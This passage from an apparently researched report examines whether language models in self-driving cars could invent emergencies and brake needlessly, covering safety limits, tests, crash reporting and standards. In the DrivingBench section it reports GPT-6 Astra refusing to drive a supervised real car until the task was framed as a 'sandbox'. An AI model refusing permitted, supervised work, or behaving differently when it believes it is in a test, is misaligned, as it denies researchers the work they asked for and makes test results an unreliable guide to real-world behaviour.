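The main objection to these designs is that their safety limits block overly bold actions, but a false emergency often leads to actions that look cautious. If the ego vehicle tried to copy a swerve it had wrongly perceived, RSS would probably help, because an evasive manoeuvre must meet the ego vehicle's duties towards every other car. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page likewise calls for evasive action only where it would not cause another collision.

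When two cars are in the same lane, RSS allows the one in front to brake at up to *B*, which is 8 m/s² here, so needless braking at 6 m/s² complies. If a car 15 m behind hits the ego vehicle, the following driver is responsible under RSS, because on the same assumptions as before that driver should have left about 79 m. The rule doesn't prevent the crash, though it may be a fair way to assign blame.

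Common test scores don't discourage needless caution much either. *Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM-RCO, a system that takes over when the cameras lose sight of something important. The researchers hid bicycles from InterFuser, an existing driving system, and compared its driving with and without LLM-RCO. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, LLM-RCO cut the average speed by 62% but raised the driving score from 36.5 to 41.8 out of 100. The score combines the distance completed with a penalty for collisions and traffic violations, and does not include speed. Some extra caution was reasonable with bicycles hidden, but the score would have been just as high if that caution had been needless. The researchers also found that general-purpose models often chose to stop when the car could have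 kept moving.

Tests by Yang and colleagues had a similar result. When the car ahead drove at a steady speed in clear daylight, VLM-MPC stayed an average of 51 m behind it, about twice the 24 m that the other controllers left. All the controllers scored 100%.

A long following distance does little harm. Sudden braking is worse, and *Vision and Language* warns that overly conservative responses can raise the risk of a rear-end collision.

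### Taking the car behind into account

RSS leaves out the car behind because including it could put contradictory limits on the ego vehicle's acceleration. Each car ahead sets a maximum, and keeping to the lowest maximum satisfies them all. A car behind would set a minimum, which could be higher than that maximum. If the car ahead required braking of at least 4 m/s² and the car behind allowed no more than 2 m/s², the ego vehicle could not obey both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore give the car in front no duty to speed up when another car approaches from behind.

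In its normal planning, the lane-choosing system by Wang and colleagues accounts for the car behind. Its controller keeps a minimum distance from the predicted positions of all cars in the chosen lane, ahead or behind. If a car were following closely and the system predicted that it would hold its speed, the controller would reject a plan to brake hard. The controller also favors covering distance, which discourages braking without cause.

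But the backup brake doesn't account for the car behind, so the system stops checking the traffic behind it when it may brake hard. Wang and colleagues call this optimistic and justify it by saying that the self-driving car usually drives faster than the other traffic. They add that a more conservative version could take the car behind into account.

A possible compromise is to limit only the braking that is based on the language model's output. If the sensors measured an imminent collision ahead, the car would still brake as hard as necessary, which avoids the conflict that RSS was designed to avoid. Otherwise, it would slow only as much as the driver behind could handle. With the same 1.5-second reaction time as before and 5 m kept in reserve, a 15 m gap would let the car slow by (15 − 5) / 1.5, or 6.7 m/s, and a 30 m gap would let it slow by 16.7 m/s. None of the systems described here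 includes such a rule, and it would depend on good rear sensors and an attentive driver behind.

In LLM-RCO, the language model attaches a condition to each action it plans, and a simple program checks the condition against the current images before the car acts. For example, the model might plan a sudden brake on condition that there is an immediate hazard. This check passes only if the hidden regions and the detected road users together fill more than 5% of the image. A single car 35 m ahead would fill far less, so the check would block the brake. Unfortunately, it would also block the brake for a pedestrian 20 m ahead, who would fill far less than 5% too.

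Adding this check raised the average driving score from 15.3 to 26.5 with one driving system and from 30.9 to 33.3 with InterFuser. The score doesn't account for needless braking, so these gains don't show whether the check prevented any.

### Warnings that arrive too late

VLM-CASE takes about 1.2 seconds to label an image, and the car then uses those labels for about two seconds until the next ones arrive. The car may therefore be acting on an image that is 3.2 seconds old, and at 30 m/s it travels about 95 m in that time. That delay is acceptable for weather and usually for the road surface. The controller runs 20 times a second, so it can respond to the car ahead without waiting for the model.

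The same schedule would be dangerous if the model could order braking. One false emergency would keep the car braking for two seconds, and at 6 m/s² it would lose 12 m/s. A single mistake would therefore cause the whole slowdown that took 20 in a row in the earlier example. A real swerve also takes only two seconds, so it might be nearly over by the time a warning took effect.

The lane-choosing system had an average delay of 1.7 seconds, compared with 55.5 seconds for an earlier system. Wang and colleagues say neither delay is realistic for a car on the road. Simulators can hide such delays. In one set of LLM-RCO tests, the simulated clock didn't count the time the model took to answer, so a slow answer carried no penalty.

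If the language model doesn't reply in time, Chen and colleagues' system, HCRMP, finds the most similar past situation it has stored and reuses that situation's weights for safety, comfort and efficiency. This keeps training going, but if the stored weights came from a false emergency, the system could repeat the mistake in a new situation.

A system could also record when each image was taken and compare the model's warning with what the tracker has measured since. Over a delay of 1.2 seconds, the swerving car in the earlier example would move about 2.1 m sideways and the car changing lanes about 0.8 m. A good tracker could tell these apart, so the system might already have the evidence to reject a false warning when it arrived.

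### When the emergency is real

Any limit on the language model also applies when the model is right. This does little harm if the sensors can detect the danger, because ordinary emergency braking can respond to a stopped car without a language model. It matters more for dangers that only the language model recognises, such as a ladder hidden by a lorry, which the model could infer from several cars swerving at the same spot.

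*Vision and Language* reports that requiring two matching captions reduced false alarms from the CLIP hazard detector, but also lowered the share of hazardous clips in which it raised any alarm from 99% to 92%. The detector was worst at recognising emergency scenes, possibly because it processes one image at a time and so cannot detect that a light is flashing.

Whether the car should brake hard when the model reports an emergency depends on how many of its alarms are false. In the earlier made-up example, a model raised 100 false alarms and 10 correct ones in 10,000 lane changes. Suppose hard braking causes a crash in one of every 100 false alarms, and ignoring a real emergency causes a crash one time in five. Braking for every alarm would then cause one crash and prevent two. With 300 false alarms, it would cause three and prevent only two. Without a measured false alarm rate, a developer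 can't yet do this calculation with real numbers.

The ego vehicle could respond more mildly by slowing at 1.5 m/s² for two seconds while it gathered more evidence. Its speed would drop from 30 to 27 m/s, and the following car would lose about 4.5 m of its gap. If the ego vehicle then had to brake at 6 m/s², it would stop in 61 m, compared with 75 m from its original speed. But it would cover 57 m during those two seconds, so this response would not keep it from hitting a ladder 50 m ahead that its sensors had missed.

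## Has this happened on public roads, and would tests or crash records show it?

A self-driving car could already have misread a lane change and braked on a public road without anyone outside the company knowing why. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has described a design in which a vision-language model can influence the car's path. Other companies have announced similar systems, but few have clearly released one. US crash reports don't include how the software interpreted the traffic, and the available tests mostly measure other errors.

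### Which cars let a language model influence their driving?

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components that interpret sensor data. One combines data from cameras, LiDAR and radar so the car can react quickly. The other is a vision-language model (VLM) that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data. It uses camera images to interpret unusual scenes. Both feed a third component, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead, and a signal from the VLM can prompt the car to turn around or take another route even if the lanes are clear.

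The VLM can therefore affect steering and braking without controlling them directly. Its output also feeds the predictions about other road users, so a false emergency could enter through those predictions. Waymo's largest models are too large to run in a car, so the company trains smaller ones with the same structure to imitate them. A conference slide from Waymo shows that the VLM produces embeddings as well as text. If the VLM influences driving through the embeddings, a misreading could slow the car without leaving any text for an investigator to read.

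Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the VLM's contributions "hints". It says VLMs are too slow for real-time control and, on their own, too poor at judging space. A separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Like the safety limits described earlier, this layer could allow needless braking, depending on how it treats the car behind. Waymo's Critic software also reviews its cars' driving for faults, including uncomfortable braking, so the company could find needless braking in its own records even without a collision.

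Passengers in Waymo's Ojai vehicles can also talk to Gemini. This assistant controls things like the air conditioning and works entirely independently of the driving system, according to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026).

The motorway example couldn't currently happen to a Waymo passenger. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in every market in November 2026 after California's ban. A lane change on a city street could still confuse the software.

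Mercedes-Benz's position is less clear. In January 2026, Electrek reported that the Mercedes CLA would be the first production car to ship with NVIDIA's complete driving software, including Alpamayo's reasoning. In August, NVIDIA wrote that the published Alpamayo models run in data centres, not in cars. Developers can use them to train smaller models for cars, and NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with these smaller models around late 2026 or early 2027.

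The Mercedes system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, had by then launched in China and North America. It steers, brakes and changes lanes in city traffic while the driver supervises. La Rocco writes in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich should get it at the end of 2026. The car La Rocco tried in California that spring used NVIDIA's Orin computer, but NVIDIA lists the newer Thor for the small Alpamayo models. The cars already on sale therefore probably don't use Alpamayo's reasoning to drive. NVIDIA says the CLA runs a conventional safety system alongside its neural network.

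In California, La Rocco found that the Mercedes drove cautiously, waiting longer than it had to and leaving gaps unused. A passenger can't tell from such hesitation whether the software has misread another driver or the developers made it cautious.

NVIDIA has since announced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with 2 billion parameters meant to run in the car itself. NVIDIA designed it to interpret the scene and plan the car's motion ten times a second, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026). The ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen NVIDIA's Alpamayo software for a planned European fleet of at least 25,000 cars, but it won't start collecting driving data in Madrid until 2027. Volvo also plans to use the software. Mercedes wants it for limousines that drive without supervision, according to Zurvas's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (2026). Potter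 notes in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of these European projects was running as a full commercial service in October 2026.

Public descriptions of other makers' systems often don't say whether they use a language model or what that model can make the car do. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driking* (2026) describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developing "end-to-end" networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network doesn't have to contain a language model. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) reports that Wayve tested one that does, a VLA called LINGO-2, on public roads. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites news reports that Li Auto and Geely had begun putting VLMs into their driving systems, but doesn't specify what those models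 could make the car do. NVIDIA lists Li Auto and XPeng among the companies that use its in-car hardware, but warns against concluding that they use Alpamayo.

| System | On public roads? | Can a language model affect braking or steering? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Yes, without a driver | Yes, indirectly, in the design Waymo describes |
| Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro | Yes, in China and North America, with a supervising driver | Probably not yet |
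| Bolt and Volvo with Alpamayo software | Planned | Probably, if they use the small reasoning model |
| Wayve's LINGO-2 | Tested | Yes |
| Li Auto and Geely | Reported in 2025 to be adding VLMs | Unclear |
| Tesla | Yes | Unclear: "end-to-end" doesn't settle it |
| XPeng | Yes | Unclear: its use of NVIDIA hardware doesn't settle it |

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't reload and try again. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo, which has the most driverless experience.

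### What would a crash report show?

Since 2021, a rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It covers crashes above a set severity in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that can both steer and control speed, was on within 30 seconds of the impact.

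The form has fields for the vehicle, the road, the weather, the car's speed, what each vehicle was doing before the crash, and where the damage was. The company also writes a short account, which it can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. The form has no field for how the software had interpreted the other vehicles, or for whether the software contained a language model.

If the ego vehicle in the motorway example braked from 30 to 18 m/s and the car 15 m behind hit it, the crash report would describe a car that slowed in its lane and was damaged at the rear. That description would also fit a car that braked for a real hazard, a phantom object or a mismeasured speed. The report might not mention the merging car, because it was not part of the collision. If the gap behind the ego vehicle were 30 m, there would be no crash to report.

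For these reasons, a crash record with no known false emergencies would be weak evidence that they don't happen. As a made-up example, suppose false emergencies caused two of 200 rear-end crashes, and an investigation identifies such a cause one time in twenty. The chance that the investigations miss both is 0.95², or about 90%, so a clean record would be almost as likely as if there had been no false emergencies at all.

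News accounts have the same limitation. Liao and colleagues mention a 2025 crash in which a Xiaomi SU7, using driver assistance, failed to slow for a motorway construction site and three people died, but the account doesn't identify which part of the software failed. They also found that VLMs failed to plan a correct path in 68.0% of work-zone cases. This result may not explain Waymo's work-zone incursions, because they did not test Waymo's system, which combines several kinds of sensor and checks its paths separately.

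An investigator would need the car's logs, including the tracked positions, any text the model wrote and the path it planned. A company could then rerun the moment with the text replaced, as researchers have done in simulation. Even detailed data may not settle the cause. In the Tesla crash in Alabama, people reading the same data report disagreed about whether the driver or the software had turned the wheel.

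### Cars also brake needlessly without language models

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. The same month, it opened another into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs from the 2017 to 2019 model years. Honda built those cars before modern VLMs existed, so their braking systems can't have misread traffic in the way this report describes.

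An ordinary software fault can produce much the same result. In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after an update caused false collision warnings and, in some cases, emergency braking. The company traced the fault to a communication failure between two onboard chips, which could make the software miscalculate other vehicles' speeds. As in the earlier example of a mismeasured speed, a better language model would not have prevented the error.

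Evidence is likely to come from drivers' complaints, like those that prompted the 2022 investigations. Each of those complaints described braking that someone in the car had noticed and thought unjustified. A complaint can reveal needless braking that never caused a crash, but not why the car braked. In a car that does use a language model, NHTSA would have to rule out all the older faults before blaming the model.

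### General-purpose models driving a Toyota Corolla

Researchers have also let language models drive a real car directly. In September 2026, Ramabadran and colleagues connected four general-purpose models to a 2022 Toyota Corolla in an empty car park and asked them to follow a 127 m course marked with cones. The models could request camera images, steer, set a speed of up to 3.5 m/s, or stop. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake.

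Each model had up to three attempts in a single conversation, so it could learn from its failures. The table shows how far each model got. The last column gives the distance a car would travel at motorway speed in the time the model typically took to issue a driving command.

| Model | Course completed on each attempt | Median time to a command | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49%, 100% | 4.9 s | 147 m |
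| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9%, 10%, 45% | 22.2 s | 666 m |
| Grok 4.6 | 8%, 11%, 10% | 12.5 s | 375 m |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 6%, 6% | 5.4 s | 162 m |

GPT-6 Astra finished the course, which is impressive for a model that probably had no special training in driving. But it took almost five minutes, and Ramabadran and colleagues estimate that a person would need well under a minute.

In 8 of the 11 attempts, the model misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that a cone's colour showed which edge of the lane it marked. It later identified this as its main mistake and said it would ignore the colours, but then drove straight ahead and failed in the same place. As with the imaginary obstacle, the model acted on a plausible explanation that the scene did not support.

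But *DrivingBench* contains no other drivers, so no model had to judge whether a car was changing lanes, or why. Needless braking would also barely affect the score, which depends first on how far the car gets and then on how long it takes. The car stopped whenever a command ran out, and Claude Fable 5.1 left it stationary for long periods while choosing what to do next. On a motorway, those stops would be far more dangerous than mistaking a lane change for an emergency.

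Ramabadran and colleagues recorded the short reason included in every driving command, so their set-up could be useful in a different test. If a second car slowly crossed the self-driving car's path, they could compare the stated reason with what the second car did. They would need many more runs, since each model had only one independent trial.

Testers would also need to word the task description carefully. During development, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive when the prompt or the tools emphasised that the car was real, and assurances about the safety driver didn't help. It drove consistently only after the researchers had removed most of those reminders and called the software a "sandbox". A model this sensitive to how the task is described might also report emergencies more or less often in a test than on the road.

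### Inserting a false reading on purpose

Engineers can insert a rare mistake and measure how the rest of the car responds, which is faster than waiting for a model to make the mistake. This method is called fault injection. Nascimento and colleagues used it to insert phantom vehicles and other false perceptions. They altered only the data that the perception system passes to the control software, so their test doesn't depend on which sensor or program caused the error.

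Five of their six types of error significantly raised the odds of a collision, but none of the six changes what another driver seems to intend. They concern only what is on the road, where it is or when the car detects it.

The method could cover intentions if the system passes them on in a readable form. In the motorway example, a tester would keep the merging car's position and speed the same and change only its label, from "changing lanes" to "swerving around an obstacle". Running the scene with each label would show how much braking the false one caused. A design that passes on embeddings has no label to change, so the tester would have to alter the numbers in the embeddings, which is much harder to do meaningfully.

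The simulated traffic would also have to react to the self-driving car. Waymo notes that in replayed recordings, the surrounding cars ignore what the self-driving car does. Nascimento and colleagues measured the smallest distance to the nearest vehicle, which could capture the danger of needless braking if a simulated driver were following behind, but would mean little if the following car were replayed from a recording. This kind of test can measure how much harm a false reading does once it occurs, but even a good simulation wouldn't make it measure how often a model produces one.

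### Do safety standards cover invented intentions?

Carmakers usually have to argue in writing that a system is acceptably safe, and international standards set out what the argument should address. The two most relevant here are ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, which fits a misread lane change. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles.

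Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, drafted a safety argument for cars in which a language model converts spoken commands into driving instructions. They start from the claim that the feature is safe and break it down into claims that need evidence. They chose late steering as the hazard, caused either by the model being slow or by it not doing what the driver wants. For the second cause, the argument covers how the developer selects, tests and restricts the model. They conclude that the evidence is incomplete for both causes.

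The researchers used an existing system called Talk2Drive to give four models 30 spoken commands. Some models replied in under 0.1 seconds, while others took many seconds. One model refused an instruction to stop. The researchers intended the test to show that such failures exist, not to measure how common they are.

This argument covers the intentions of the person in the car, not those of other drivers. Feakins and colleagues mention hallucination as an unsolved problem but make no claim about it. They hope that others will reuse the argument's structure for different faults. A version for false emergencies could treat needless braking as the hazard and a misread intention as one of its causes. The developer would then need evidence of how often the model misreads ordinary lane changes, and no published study provides it.

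They also point out that, even with that evidence, a carmaker that buys a general-purpose model can't document its development as it would for software built specifically for the car, because the carmaker doesn't control the model's training data or design.

In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) propose a test that carmakers could run before choosing a model. They showed GPT-4o, GPT-4.5-preview and LLaVA 1,000 daytime street images from nuScenes and asked each model to list the relevant objects. Software then compared the lists with labels made by people. This avoids relying on a second language model as the judge, which could also hallucinate.

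The researchers' labels may be less certain than their reported perfect agreement suggests. Two people each labelled half of the images and then checked the other's work, and a reviewer is more likely to accept a finished label than to choose the same one independently.

For false emergencies, the bigger problem is the answer format. The prompt allows only a list of objects from seven categories, such as "car, car, bus". A model that mistook the merging car for one swerving around an obstacle would still answer "car" and get full marks. It couldn't list the imagined obstacle either, because the categories don't include debris, ladders or cones. Each question also comes with a single image, so the model couldn't tell a gentle lane change from an abrupt one even if asked.

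Extending this test to intentions would require more categories, video for the models, and labels based on accurate tracks of each vehicle's movement. People could use those tracks to mark a lane change as smooth or abrupt. For the driver's motive, they could only mark whether the recording contains evidence for the motive the model gives.
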